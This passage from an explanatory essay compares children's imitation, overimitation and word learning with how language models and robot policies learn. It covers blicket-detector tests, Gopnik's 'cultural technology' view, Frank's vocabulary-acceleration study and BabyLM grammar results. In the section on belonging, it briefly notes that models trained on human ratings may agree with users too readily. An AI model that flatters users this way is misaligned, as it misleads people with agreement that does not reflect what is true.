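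The children still copied the useless steps, and those who had done best in training copied them as often as the rest. A comparison group of 62 children, who worked out the objects for themselves, rarely used the irrelevant parts. The odds of using those parts were higher among children who had watched the adult, by a factor of 147 on one object and five on the object with the weakest effect.

Later tests gave children less reason to copy. After telling the children that the study was over, the experimenter pretended to be in a hurry and asked them to check whether the toys were back inside the objects. On two of the three objects, the children copied about as often as before. Another 29 children received an explicit warning that the adult might do something silly and that they should do only what was necessary, but they copied no less often than unwarned children.

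The final experiment looked for a limit to this copying, using an object with two halves. One half contained a toy, and the adult performed a useless action on the other. Children often copied the action when a connector joined the halves, but when a gap separated them, they performed it no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. Lyons and colleagues argued that children could not believe in a mechanism that worked across empty space. The gap should have made no difference if the children were merely playing a copying game.

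Another possible explanation for the gap is that a child who thinks of the demonstration as "the way to open this thing" might leave out an action on a separate object without having any theory of how the toy comes out. Copying on one of the three objects also fell sharply once the children thought the study was over, which would be surprising if they had formed a fixed belief that the useless step was part of how the object worked.

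Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a different explanation, in which children treat the extra step as a rule about how to do the task. They would then expect everyone to follow it and regard leaving it out as a mistake. Adults follow many rules like this, such as clinking glasses before drinking. Children may also copy to show that they like the demonstrator or want to belong to the same group.

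Several results are hard to explain by mistaken beliefs about how objects work. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014) tested 94 children aged five to eight with familiar objects that required little causal reasoning, and still found substantial overimitation. Overimitation increased with age, although older children should understand the objects better. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* reports that adults copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschool children do.

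Adults also copy useless actions outside the laboratory. For *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), Whiten, Allan and colleagues put a puzzle box in a public area of Edinburgh Zoo. A researcher posing as a visitor opened it with a mixture of useful and useless steps while real visitors approached. Most of the children and adults who then tried the box repeated every useless step, though nobody had offered to show them how to open it or pressed them to copy.

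No single explanation accounts for all this. Hoehl and colleagues conclude that how much people overimitate depends on the task, the demonstrator and whether they want to learn a skill or get on with someone. For example, a person may copy an odd step on an unfamiliar machine in case it matters, but may copy one at a wedding because it is the custom.

### What teaching adds

A learner who only watches has to guess which parts of an action are important. A teacher can repeat the important parts, point out mistakes and explain reasons that movements can't show. Even one word can help. Horner and Whiten contrast their results with a study by Want and Harris, in which an adult said "Oops" after each accidental action and three-year-olds learned from these actions without copying them.

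The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra have proposed that children are especially ready to learn when they notice signs that someone is teaching them, such as eye contact or the sound of their own name, because they then expect to see something worth remembering. The theory could help to explain overimitation, in which children copy unnecessary actions, because an adult who catches a child's eye and then taps a box seems to present the tap as part of the lesson.

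The evidence for this is mixed. The visitors at Edinburgh Zoo copied someone who wasn't teaching them. Marsh and colleagues found that older children copied more from a live demonstrator than from a video, which suggests that another person's presence matters. But they also copied more when the demonstrator did not make eye contact. Signs of teaching may affect what children learn, but they aren't necessary for overimitation.

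Explicit teaching has limits too. In the experiments by Lyons and colleagues, 76 per cent of children aged four and over achieved the top score for recognising useless actions on familiar containers, compared with 41 per cent of younger children. Neither group could reliably apply the lesson to a new object a few minutes later. Infants also learn from other people without teaching or imitation, by picking up statistical patterns in the speech around them.

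### Faithful copying and culture

Human technology improves over generations because people can start from what their predecessors worked out. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* suggests that this process may require both faithful imitation and innovation. Tomasello compared it to a ratchet because new ideas move it forward and faithful copying stops it from slipping back.

Small differences in copying accuracy can greatly change the chance that a long procedure is passed on intact. Suppose a recipe has ten essential steps, and learners reproduce each one correctly 90 per cent of the time. The chance of the whole recipe surviving one handover from teacher to learner is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, and the chance of it surviving five is about half a per cent. If learners get each step right 99 per cent of the time, those chances rise to 90 and 61 per cent. Real communities do better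 than this because a learner can watch several people and correct mistakes, but long procedures still need accurate copying.

Emulation can preserve a technique if each learner can work it out again from the result. It fails when an essential step has no visible purpose. Cooks in Mexico and Central America have traditionally boiled maize with lime or wood ash, which makes its niacin, a B vitamin, available to the body. Someone who wanted only soft maize could leave out the lime and see nothing wrong. Where people adopted maize as a staple without this treatment, many developed pellagra, a disease caused by lack of niacin.

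Copying everything can therefore be a reasonable policy for a novice, because two useless taps on a box waste a few seconds, while leaving out the lime can be fatal. But useless steps then survive along with the essential ones until someone with more knowledge or less patience tries leaving them out.

Some researchers attribute the slow accumulation of culture in other animals partly to the absence of overimitation. However, animals may instead have trouble representing complicated techniques, as *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* acknowledges. Chimpanzees' local traditions also complicate the argument. *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee* describes experiments in which techniques spread through groups of chimpanzees by copying. It also reports that chimpanzees failed to learn when an apparatus seemed to operate by itself,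 so even a species known for emulation needed to see another individual act, not just the result.

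## Which features of human imitation do machines share, and which do they lack?

Machines can copy unfamiliar patterns and learn from teaching, as people can. But imitation training doesn't give them a wish to belong to a group or practice at testing ideas in the world, and developers make most of the choices about whom and what they copy. The biggest difference between text models and robot policies is that text models never face the correspondence problem. In the best-known comparison with children, from 2023, language models were worse than children at finding new uses for objects and at discovering how an unfamiliar machine worked. By 2026, the strongest models matched or beat adults on the standard version of the machine task.

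| Feature | People | Text models | Robot policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying something new | Often after one or a few demonstrations | Yes, while the example is in the context | Usually after many demonstrations |
| Correspondence problem | Must turn what they see into a movement | Absent, because examples are already tokens | Absent if a person operates the robot, present if it learns from human video |
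| Choosing whom and what to copy | The learner chooses, though not always well | Developers choose the texts, and the context narrows the style | Developers choose the demonstrations |
| Reading the goal | By eighteen months at the latest | Partly, from clues in the text | Little, unless someone supplies the goal |
| Copying in order to belong | Yes | No | No |
| Being taught | Yes | Yes, by examples, corrections and instructions | Partly |
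| Acting on the world | From infancy | Not in pretraining, but often in later training and use | Not in cloning, but in reinforcement learning |

### A demonstration in the learner's own form

A baby who copies an adult's tongue movement has to convert what it sees into a movement of its own. Language models don't face this problem because their training data already contains the outputs they have to produce. If a writer wrote "milk", the training example contains the token for "milk", and the model is trained to give that token a high probability. Software agents that learn from recorded clicks also avoid the problem, as did Pomerleau's van, whose training data contained steering directions.

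Robots, too, often don't have to convert a person's movements into their own commands. When a person operates a robot arm by remote control, the recording contains the arm's commands, because the operator has already done the conversion. A video of someone using their bare hands contains no such commands, and the robot's gripper may have two fingers instead of five. Engineers can track the hand and use its position as a target for the gripper, but this doesn't reveal how much force the hand applied. Lifting an egg looks much like lifting a stone of the same size, so a robot that copied only the visible movement might crush the egg.

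A robot can learn to convert what it sees into motor commands by moving its arm and associating each command with what its camera records. According to Heyes's theory, babies can learn in much the same way by watching their own hands. A robot that learns from human video therefore shares a central difficulty of human imitation, but a text model doesn't, even though it is far better at reproducing what people do.

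Thorpe's definition of true imitation also required the act to be new or improbable for the copier. Language models can meet this requirement. After reading two sentences that use an invented verb, a model can use the verb correctly in a third, with the right endings. But its parameters don't change, so it loses the verb when the context ends unless some other system stores it. By contrast, many of the 14-month-olds in Meltzoff's light-box study still copied the adult's odd action a week later. A cloned robot policy permanently stores what it learns in its parameters, but it usually needs many demonstrations to learn a new task.

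### Whom and what to copy

The next-token loss weights every author's tokens equally, so if most pages in a corpus repeat a myth, the model will usually repeat it unless the context points to a better-informed author. By contrast, a child who had found one of two adults unreliable could stop listening to that adult.

Developers choose which authors a model can imitate when they filter the corpus, and users narrow that choice with a prompt, such as one that attributes the answers to "Professor Smith". But the model imitates whichever author the context suggests, including an unreliable one.

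Children also choose which parts of a demonstration to copy. In *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*, Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues showed 39 children aged three to five and 21 capuchin monkeys a sequence of two actions followed by a reward. The children used both social and physical information to decide which actions to copy, and the monkeys did not.

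In Meltzoff's study, toddlers who saw only failed attempts to pull a dumbbell apart usually pulled it apart themselves. Behavioural cloning has no comparable way to filter out a demonstrator's mistakes. If the demonstrator's hand slips off the dumbbell in every recording, the policy learns to reproduce the slip.

A text model has a better chance of identifying the goal, because writers often state it. After a sentence such as "her hand slipped off the end again", a good prediction of the next sentence depends on what the woman was trying to do. But a model that can describe a person's aim may still copy the person's useless steps when it acts, as the children in Lyons's study copied steps they had been trained to recognise as silly.

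The overimitation experiments seem to have no well-known counterpart for language or vision models, though one would be fairly easy to build. A model would watch or read about someone tapping a box, opening it and taking out a prize, and would then control a simulated hand. The box would be clear in some trials and opaque in others, and control trials would have no demonstration. A model that copied the tap only with the opaque box would resemble Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees, while one that copied it with both would resemble the children. In further trials, the demonstrator could call the tap an accident or a custom. The boxes would have to be new, because descriptions of the original experiments are probably in the training data.

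### Teaching and belonging

A demonstrator who explains what matters can partly make up for the machine's missing filter for relevance. *CIVIL* (2025) applies this idea to robots, whose policies otherwise tend towards causal confusion. During a demonstration, people place physical markers to show which positions matter and say in ordinary language which objects do. The training program uses the words to mask irrelevant parts of the camera image, and the markers to train the network to extract the important positions. The robot no longer needs the markers or the spoken explanations when it later works alone. The method depends on the teacher's care, since a person may forget to mention an essential object or may mention an irrelevant one.

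Text models can be taught in more ways. Developers can fine-tune them on chosen answers or on corrections of the models' mistakes, as Ishmam and Marino did with web agents. Users can also give instructions in the context, such as "the tap was a mistake, so leave it out", and current models usually follow instructions this plain. The children in Lyons's study heard a similar warning but still copied the useless steps.

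Machines don't recognise when they are being taught, as young children may do from eye contact or the sound of their own name. In fine-tuning, developers choose examples that they think deserve special attention and train the model further on them. The model's parameters would change in the same way if those examples had ended up in the training data by accident.

Copying in order to belong is harder to find in machines. A language model can reproduce a group's slang, but the log loss has no term for being accepted. Later training can produce behaviour that looks similar. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more probable. The resulting model may agree with users too readily, as a newcomer to a group might. But this tendency comes from ratings used in training, and no friendship or membership depends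 on whether the model agrees with the next user.

### Do language models emulate?

By the psychologists' definitions, a language model arguably emulates writers rather than imitates them, because it reproduces their results by its own means. It trains on finished articles, not on the drafting behind them, and produces similar ones by arithmetic, from the first token to the last. In the same way, someone who has never watched a potter might learn to copy finished pots with a mould.

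The problem with this view is that emulators can drop details that don't contribute to the result. Suppose an author wants to tell readers when a museum opens. The author's spelling mistake and stock phrase don't help with that, yet the next-token loss penalises a model for failing to predict them, just as it does for getting the hour wrong. In this respect, pretraining is closer to overimitation.

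The disagreement is about what counts as the result. If the result is the text, the model emulates, since it produces the same text by a different process. But if the result is what the author wanted the text to achieve, the model copies the form and may miss the result entirely, as when it gives an invented birthday in an expert's confident tone.

Other kinds of training are easier to classify. A policy cloned from a driver's steering copies actions in their original order, which is imitation in a fairly strict sense, although the policy doesn't understand why the driver took them. Reinforcement learning encourages emulation when it rewards a model for writing a program that passes its tests, regardless of how the model wrote it. Many current models have been trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, so neither "imitation" nor "emulation" describes all of their training.

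### Imitation engines

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, the psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) use "imitation" more broadly, for any reuse of knowledge and skills that people already have. They call large language models "imitation engines". In their view, a language model is a *cultural technology*, like writing, print or the library, which gives people access to what others have found out. They don't consider it an individual mind whose intelligence one could measure.

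"Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation" (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) distinguishes transmission from the search for truth. Perception and scientific theories aim to represent the world accurately, and new evidence can overturn them. Transmission passes on what others think or do whether or not it is correct, as in overimitation. Yiu and colleagues argue that cultural progress needs both, but that nothing in the next-token objective serves to find out what is true.

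Yiu and colleagues accept that imitation can produce new things. Someone who knows that a short ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a longer ladder will reach a higher one. They call this interpolation, generalising within what is already known, and contrast it with innovation, which goes beyond it. Psychologists can use language models to test which abilities transmission alone can produce. If a model trained only on text learns to produce grammatical sentences, for example, then transmission is enough for that ability. If the model doesn't acquire an ability, that ability may require contact with the world.

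### The compass, the ruler and the teapot

Yiu and colleagues tested imitation and innovation with two kinds of question about the same objects. In one item, the goal is to draw a circle without a compass. The options are a ruler, which people associate with compasses but doesn't help; a teapot, whose round base can be traced; and a stove, which is irrelevant. The innovation question is which object to use, and the imitation question is which object goes best with a compass. The expected answer to the imitation question is the ruler.

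The participants were 42 children aged three to seven, who saw animations of each problem, and 30 adults. Five language models received the problems as text. The models' answers sometimes changed with the order of the options, so each one answered every question six times, once for each possible order.

| | Matching objects | Choosing a new tool |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
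| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| FLAN-T5 (XXL) | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.87% |

Every model did worse at choosing a tool than at matching objects, while adults did better at choosing a tool. On the tool task, text-davinci-003 scored 8.87 per cent, far below the 33 per cent expected from random choice among three options. It therefore favoured the wrong objects, as one would expect if it relied on which words occur together.

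The evidence about GPT-4 is weaker. GPT-4 scored well below the adults but only 9.3 points below the children. With standard errors of 4.3 points for GPT-4 and 3.2 for the children, that gap is about 1.7 times their combined standard error, so chance could plausibly explain it. Yiu and colleagues also couldn't tell whether GPT-4 beat the other models because it had trained on images or because of human feedback.

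The matching question is an odd measure of imitation because it tests knowledge of associations, and nobody demonstrates anything for the participant to copy. The experiment therefore shows that the models of 2023 were better at identifying which objects go together than at finding other uses for them. It doesn't show how well they copy. It also can't show whether the gap in choosing tools remains, since GPT-4 is now several generations old. Repeating the test would require new items, because the teapot answer has been in print since 2023 and may be in newer models' training data.

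### The blicket detector

The paper's other test concerns causal discovery. A *blicket detector* is a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Both the machine and the word are invented, so nobody can answer from what they have already heard. The learner has to find out which blocks are blickets and whether the machine follows an OR rule, in which any one blicket switches it on, or an AND rule, in which all the blickets must be on it together.

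Suppose there are four blocks, A to D, and only A and B are blickets. With 16 possible sets of blickets and two possible rules, the learner starts with 32 explanations. The learner then tries each block alone. Under the OR rule, A and B switch the machine on while C and D do not, which leaves one explanation. Under the AND rule, nothing happens. If the machine works at all, the learner knows that it needs a combination, but 11 are possible: six pairs, four sets of three, and all four blocks. The learner therefore needs more tests to identify an AND rule, and one who gives up early may never consider it.

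Four-year-olds played freely with a virtual detector and worked out how to operate it. Yiu and colleagues report that several language models, including early versions of ChatGPT, received the children's observations in words but did not infer the right kind of rule. Agents trained by behavioural cloning or reinforcement learning also struggled, even though they had far more training than the children.

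Part of that difference may have come from reading about tests instead of choosing them. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave 306 adults a version with four objects. One group ran their own tests, and each member of a second group watched the tests and results of someone in the first. Under the AND rule, 69 per cent of those who ran their own tests identified the objects that worked the machine, compared with 45 per cent of those who watched, even though both groups saw the same evidence. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests instead, and only 12 per cent succeeded.

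GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, let language models run their own tests in a text game. The models usually identified the blickets under an OR rule but often failed under an AND rule, especially with eight objects. A simple program that always chose the most informative test succeeded under both rules every time. The models improved when given that program's observations, but most still made mistakes, so their errors came partly from their reasoning and not just their choice of tests.

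GX-Chen and colleagues also repeated a psychology experiment first run on people. Participants saw evidence that a machine followed an AND rule, then ambiguous evidence about new objects on the same machine. Four-year-olds applied the AND rule to the new objects, but adults and most of the models tended to fall back on OR. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models learned this habit from text that adults wrote, in which case their error comes from imitating people.

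Models do not copy every human bias. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* tested more than 20 language models on problems with two possible causes of one effect, such as an alarm that a burglar or the wind might set off. If the alarm sounds and the wind turns out to be strong, a burglar becomes less likely, but people typically lower their estimate too little. Most of the models didn't share this bias, and they reasoned more strictly by rule than people did.

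By 2026 the results on the standard puzzle were very different. Samiei and colleagues gave six models the same nexiom task as the adults who ran their own tests, and counted the runs that ended with both the objects and the rule correct.

| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults running their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
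| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. Samiei and colleagues picked their "top" human participants because all their answers were correct, so no model could have scored higher. They emphasise that models still fall short of this group on AND rules. The top participants used fewer tests under the AND rule, 8.5 on average, against 10.4 in GPT-5's successful runs and 11.2 for successful adults overall.

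Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) report in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard puzzle when given only a description of the task. They then changed the rule partway through without warning. The puzzle machine at first responded to two particular blocks together, but after three successes it responded only to a different block. The unaided model found the new rule in 79 of the 81 runs in which it kept testing after the change, although Alderete and colleagues argue that current agents lack the ability to revise their whole set of hypotheses. In a smaller experiment where the new rule required three blocks together, the unaided model's success rate fell to 80 per cent. The rate was 100 per cent with added software that laid out the stages of an investigation and checked for a change of rule. In a larger follow-up, 94 per cent of the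 gain in accuracy was attributed to the staged plan.

Practice may explain some of this progress. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a public library of exercises for reinforcement learning, includes blicket puzzles, and Yiu and colleagues had already noticed that some models cited published blicket papers in their answers. Changing the word to "nexiom" doesn't disguise the structure of the puzzle. A changing rule is a better safeguard, because a memorised solution stops working. The 2026 studies show that the best models have caught up with adults on the standard task. They tested no children, so they don't show how those models compare with four-year-olds on the ambiguous evidence that adults handle badly.

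### Is a language model still a library?

Gopnik still holds the cultural-technology view, which *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) presents through three stories, about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. The John Templeton Foundation reports a talk in which she used the first two. In the golem legend, people bring a clay figure to life and lose control of it, which she thinks is the wrong picture of AI. In the stone soup story, travellers promise villagers soup made from stones, and the villagers supply all the real ingredients. She compares language models to the stones, and the millions of people who write and rate text to the villagers. She also said that four-year-olds are very good at thinking of something new, and that large models are "terrible" at it.

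The economist Tyler Cowen challenged Alison Gopnik in Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025). Cowen argued that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do more than summarise the internet. He said that they prove theorems and can solve an economics problem he has just made up better than most economists. Gopnik replied that such models find patterns in the problem-solving steps people have written down and reproduce them on new problems. She compared them to a library, which contains more law than any lawyer knows but which nobody thinks is a lawyer.

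The library comparison fits a model that recalls a statute better than one that solves a nexiom puzzle. Solving the puzzle involves choosing a test, reading the result and choosing the next test accordingly, which a library can't do. The model may well have learned how to experiment from human text, but students also learn this from teachers and textbooks, and what they go on to discover can still be new. AI systems have also settled well-known open problems in mathematics, whose answers were not in any library.

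These results count less against the narrower claim in the 2023 paper. Yiu and colleagues asked what a system can learn from human text alone, and said that reinforcement learning systems might come closer to seeking the truth. Reasoning models have had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show that imitation was enough. In tests by Samiei and colleagues, DeepSeek-reasoner solved far more puzzles than DeepSeek-chat, which fits the idea that something beyond copying text made the difference. The gap could also reflect the extra time that a reasoning model spends on each answer.

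Gopnik told the Templeton Foundation's reporter that she would change her mind if a system explored the external world by itself and revised its views according to what it found. An agent with a blicket detector does this in a tiny artificial world with a few simple rules. The physical world is a much harder test. Gopnik told Cowen that two-year-olds experiment with it and get new data from it, as robotics does, and that language models are not good at this. She described a video of her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He hardly tried to eat it, but banged it, picked it up and turned it over to see what would happen. A robot trained by behavioural cloning on adults eating avocados would learn to scoop but would learn none of the boy's experiments, because adults don't perform them at the table.

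## Do children and language models learn language from the same signal?

Children and language models both learn from which sounds or words tend to follow others. Children also use other information, such as where an adult is looking and whether anyone understands them, and they need far less language than large models train on. Vocabulary records suggest that children learn more from each hour of speech as they grow older, while small language models trained on similar speech improve at a steady rate. Princeton researchers produced models whose vocabularies grew much as children's did, but the researchers had fitted the models' settings to those children's records.

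### Predicting what comes next

People leave few pauses between words when they speak, so a baby has to work out where each word begins and ends. In *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants* (1996), Saffran, Aslin and Newport tested whether babies can do this from the order of syllables alone. The babies listened for two minutes to a synthetic voice repeating four invented words, including "golatu" and "daropi", in random order without pauses. Within a word, the next syllable was always the same, so "la" always followed "go". After a word, any of the other three could follow. The babies later listened longer to sequences that straddled a boundary, such as "tudaro", than to the words, which shows that they could tell the two apart using only the order of the syllables.

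Next-token prediction would pick up the same pattern. The recording contains twelve equally common syllables, so a model that has learned only their frequencies has a loss of log 12, or 2.48 nats, per syllable. A model that has learned their order has an average loss of 0.37 nats per syllable. Its loss is zero within a word and rises to log 3, or 1.10 nats, at the start of each new word, so the rises mark the word boundaries.

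Adults seem to predict language too, as Shannon's guessing game suggested. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) cite evidence that a language model's word probabilities help predict people's reading times, eye movements and brain activity. They think this suggests that the brain predicts the next word. The evidence is indirect, because an unlikely word may just be harder to fit into the sentence once people reach it. It also doesn't show that children learn by correcting wrong predictions.

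### The data gap

A child has heard at most about 30 to 40 million words by the age of three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). Developers routinely train language models on trillions of words. At 40 million words every three years, a child would need 750,000 years to hear ten trillion. Researchers call this difference the *data gap*.

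Part of the gap exists because large models learn much that a three-year-old doesn't, such as law, chemistry and several programming languages. It is fairer to train models on about as much language as a child hears and test both on the same words, as Frank did.

Frank's data on children came from checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. The five datasets covered 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. Each child had at least three checklists from different ages, because one checklist can't show how the pace of learning changes.

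Frank analysed the checklists with an *accumulator model*, in which each word has a bucket. Each time the child hears the word, a drop falls into its bucket, and the child knows the word once the bucket is full. Even if all the drops are the same size, a child's vocabulary can seem to grow suddenly in the second year because many buckets fill at around the same time. A sudden rise in vocabulary therefore doesn't prove that the child has become a better learner.

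Frank's version also allows the size of the drops to change with age. The odds that a child says a particular word are

odds = C × (t/18)^κ

Here t is the child's age in months, and C depends on the difficulty of the word and the child's general efficiency at learning. In four sets of home recordings, the amount of speech children heard per hour changed little with age, so t also stands for the total speech heard. The exponent κ (kappa) determines how fast the odds grow. If κ is 1, every hour of speech adds the same amount to the buckets, and if κ is higher, later hours add more.

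Suppose a child has a 20 per cent chance of saying "spoon" at 18 months. The chance then grows as follows.

| Age | κ = 1 | κ = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 20% | 20% |
| 20 months | 22% | 47% |
| 24 months | 25% | 89% |

With κ at 12, an hour of speech at 24 months adds about 24 times as much to the bucket as an hour at 18 months.

The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five datasets. Children varied widely, but the fitted model put 99.5 per cent of them above 1. With κ fixed at 1, the model could match the data only if the ages at which children learn the words ranged from 5 months to 21 years. Frank also used five earlier checklists to predict the next one for 371 Norwegian children. Allowing for acceleration improved the prediction for 92 per cent of the children.

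### Steady returns in language models

Frank then trained GPT-2 models, a small, old type of language model, on up to 24 million words from transcripts of conversations with young children. That is roughly as many words as a three-year-old has heard. In one series, Frank trained 180 models on 18 amounts of text, starting at half a million words, and measured how quickly the loss on each checklist word fell as the amount grew. When converted to the same scale as the children's results, the models' κ stayed near 1.

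Each doubling of the text removed about 20 per cent of the loss that more data could still remove, whether the increase was from one million words to two or from 12 million to 24. Children's returns, calculated in a similar way, rose with age.

One weakness of the comparison is that κ measures how abruptly a child starts saying a word, and either bigger drops or a sharp threshold could make that change abrupt. If children stay silent until the bucket is completely full, even a steady drip will make a word appear suddenly. Frank's formula assumes a fixed sharpness for the threshold. Letting the sharpness vary between words left κ far above 1, but that doesn't establish how sharp the threshold is overall. A language model's loss can fall gradually without crossing any threshold. Frank also points out that parents' reports partly reflect how well children can speak. A toddler whose pronunciation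 improves may seem to learn dozens of words at once.

Estimates of how often children hear a word before they say it give more direct evidence of acceleration. Within each class of words, such as nouns or verbs, the number of hearings falls steeply for words that children learn later. In Frank's example, a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. The trend may be somewhat exaggerated, since a rare word that takes thousands of hearings can't be among the words children know by age three.

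If children do accelerate, maturation is a likely cause. Their memory improves and they process speech faster, so they can take in more of each sentence. Frank, Marchman and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, combined data from many studies and found that word recognition improves continuously up to age five and is closely tied to early vocabulary.

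Children may also use the words they know to learn new ones. If there is a spoon and a whisk on the table, a child who knows "spoon" and hears "pass me the whisk" can guess that the whisk is the other object. Frank doubts that simpler or better-ordered speech explains the acceleration, because parents don't usually adjust their language closely to a child's level. Arranging training text from easy to hard hasn't reliably helped language models.

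Large language models can use a new word after a few examples, much as the preschooler did with "ibex", but Frank notes that this ability typically appears only after far more training text than any child hears. The steady returns therefore describe small models during ordinary training, and don't rule out a language model learning a word quickly.

### A model for each child

A study published in *Science* in November 2026 seems to support the opposite view, as Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) reported in the Russian magazine *N + 1*. Uri Hasson's group at Princeton trained a separate model for each of eight children on speech recorded in that child's home. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) describes the larger collection that these recordings come from. Cameras and microphones ran for 12 to 14 hours a day in 15 American homes with 17 infants, for a median of 944 days.

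The models in the group's preprint, *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026), start without any knowledge of language and receive sound instead of text. One network learns to sort 20-millisecond units of sound into 512 types. A second network predicts the next unit from the earlier ones, so it performs next-token prediction on tokens that the first network learned.

Each model went through its child's days in order. It received two hours of speech a day at first and eight from the age of 14 months, to reflect how long babies are awake. At the end of each day, it trained on samples from earlier days, more often from recent ones. The researchers compare this to the replay of memories during sleep. They counted a word as learned once the model had confidently predicted its sounds 15 times in speech it had not yet trained on.

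On average, the models learned to distinguish 37.5 of the 39 basic speech sounds of English, mostly within 12 to 15 months of simulated life. Their vocabularies also grew much like the children's. At 12 months, a child the researchers call Coral understood 97 words on the parents' checklist, and a curve fitted to the growth of her model's vocabulary gave 91. Across all eight children, the models reached vocabulary milestones an average of 22 days before or after the children did. However, after 16 months, parents no longer reported which words a child understood, so the later comparisons use a curve extended from earlier data.

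The number of words Coral's model learned depended heavily on how much speech it received. With a tenth of the daily speech, it learned none of the 649 checklist words by 24 months. With 30 per cent, it learned 80, and with 70 per cent, it learned about nine-tenths as many as with the full amount. Replay also mattered, as the model did poorly when it received each day's amount of speech only one to five times. Going beyond 25 to 30 times helped little.

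These results don't necessarily show what children need. If the other settings stayed the same, a model trained on a tenth of the speech also got about a tenth as many parameter updates, and one without replay got even fewer. Neural networks usually need many passes through a small dataset, so replay may have helped through extra training rather than anything specific to sleep.

### Do the two studies conflict?

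The Princeton models' vocabularies accelerated as children's do, but this does not refute Frank, because the studies measure different things. Raviv and colleagues count the words that have passed a threshold, and such a count can rise sharply even when every step of learning is the same size. Frank measures how the loss on individual words falls as the amount of text grows. The Princeton models could match a child's vocabulary curve and still have a κ near 1 on Frank's measure.

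The researchers also adjusted each model to its child. They set the number of parameter updates per hour of speech based on the age when the child understood 50 words. They timed an increase in the second network's learning rate to the age when the child knew roughly half the words on the checklist, and chose the amount of replay that best matched the child's progress. These adjustments partly explain the close match in timing. The models only partly reproduced the differences in how steeply the children's vocabularies grew.

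The rising learning rate is especially relevant to Frank's question because it makes later speech count for more, roughly as it does for children in Frank's model. The researchers justify it by arguing that a learner needs stable speech sounds before it can learn words. Such a change may well occur in children, but here the experimenters set it themselves. A better test would use the same settings for every child, keep the learning rate constant and calculate κ from the loss.

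The study shows that a network can learn the sounds of thousands of words from the speech in one home, but the network trained on the same recordings repeatedly. Coral heard roughly ten million words a year, and 25 passes over that many words amount to about 250 million words of training. The task was also easier than a baby's in some ways, because Raviv and colleagues replaced the recordings with clear synthetic speech made from transcripts, mostly to remove background noise and echoes.

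"Learning a word" also means less for the model than for the child. The model can predict the sounds that complete "banana", but it has never seen a banana. A parent who marks "banana" as understood has probably watched the child reach for the right fruit.

### Grammar from ten million words

Children also learn how to combine words. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the speech children hear fits too many possible grammars for them to find the right one without inborn constraints. For example, turning "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question requires moving the "is" of the main clause to the front. A simpler rule, moving the first "is", works for most short sentences, but here it produces "Is the boy who smiling is happy?"

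In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers compete to train the best language model on no more than 10 million or 100 million words. Many of the tests use *minimal pairs*, two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

Bazin and colleagues compared the strongest models. On BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 minimal pairs, the best model scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90 per cent. The best model combines next-token prediction with filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. GPT-2, which uses only next-token prediction, scored 75 per cent after 100 million words.

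The models did worse on the constructions behind Chomsky's argument. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent on a test of these constructions and did barely better than chance at forming questions. Training on 50 million words didn't help with questions, although children have heard about that many words by the age of five, when they process grammar much like adults. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the results don't refute Chomsky's argument. The models' failures don't prove it either, since another kind of network might succeed.

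Language models didn't consistently learn better from speech to children than from other text. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored as well on BLiMP as those trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. A child would presumably struggle to learn language from encyclopedia articles, so this result suggests that the models learn differently. Bazin and colleagues suggest that children may respond to features of speech that the models can't use, such as whether the speaker is their caretaker.

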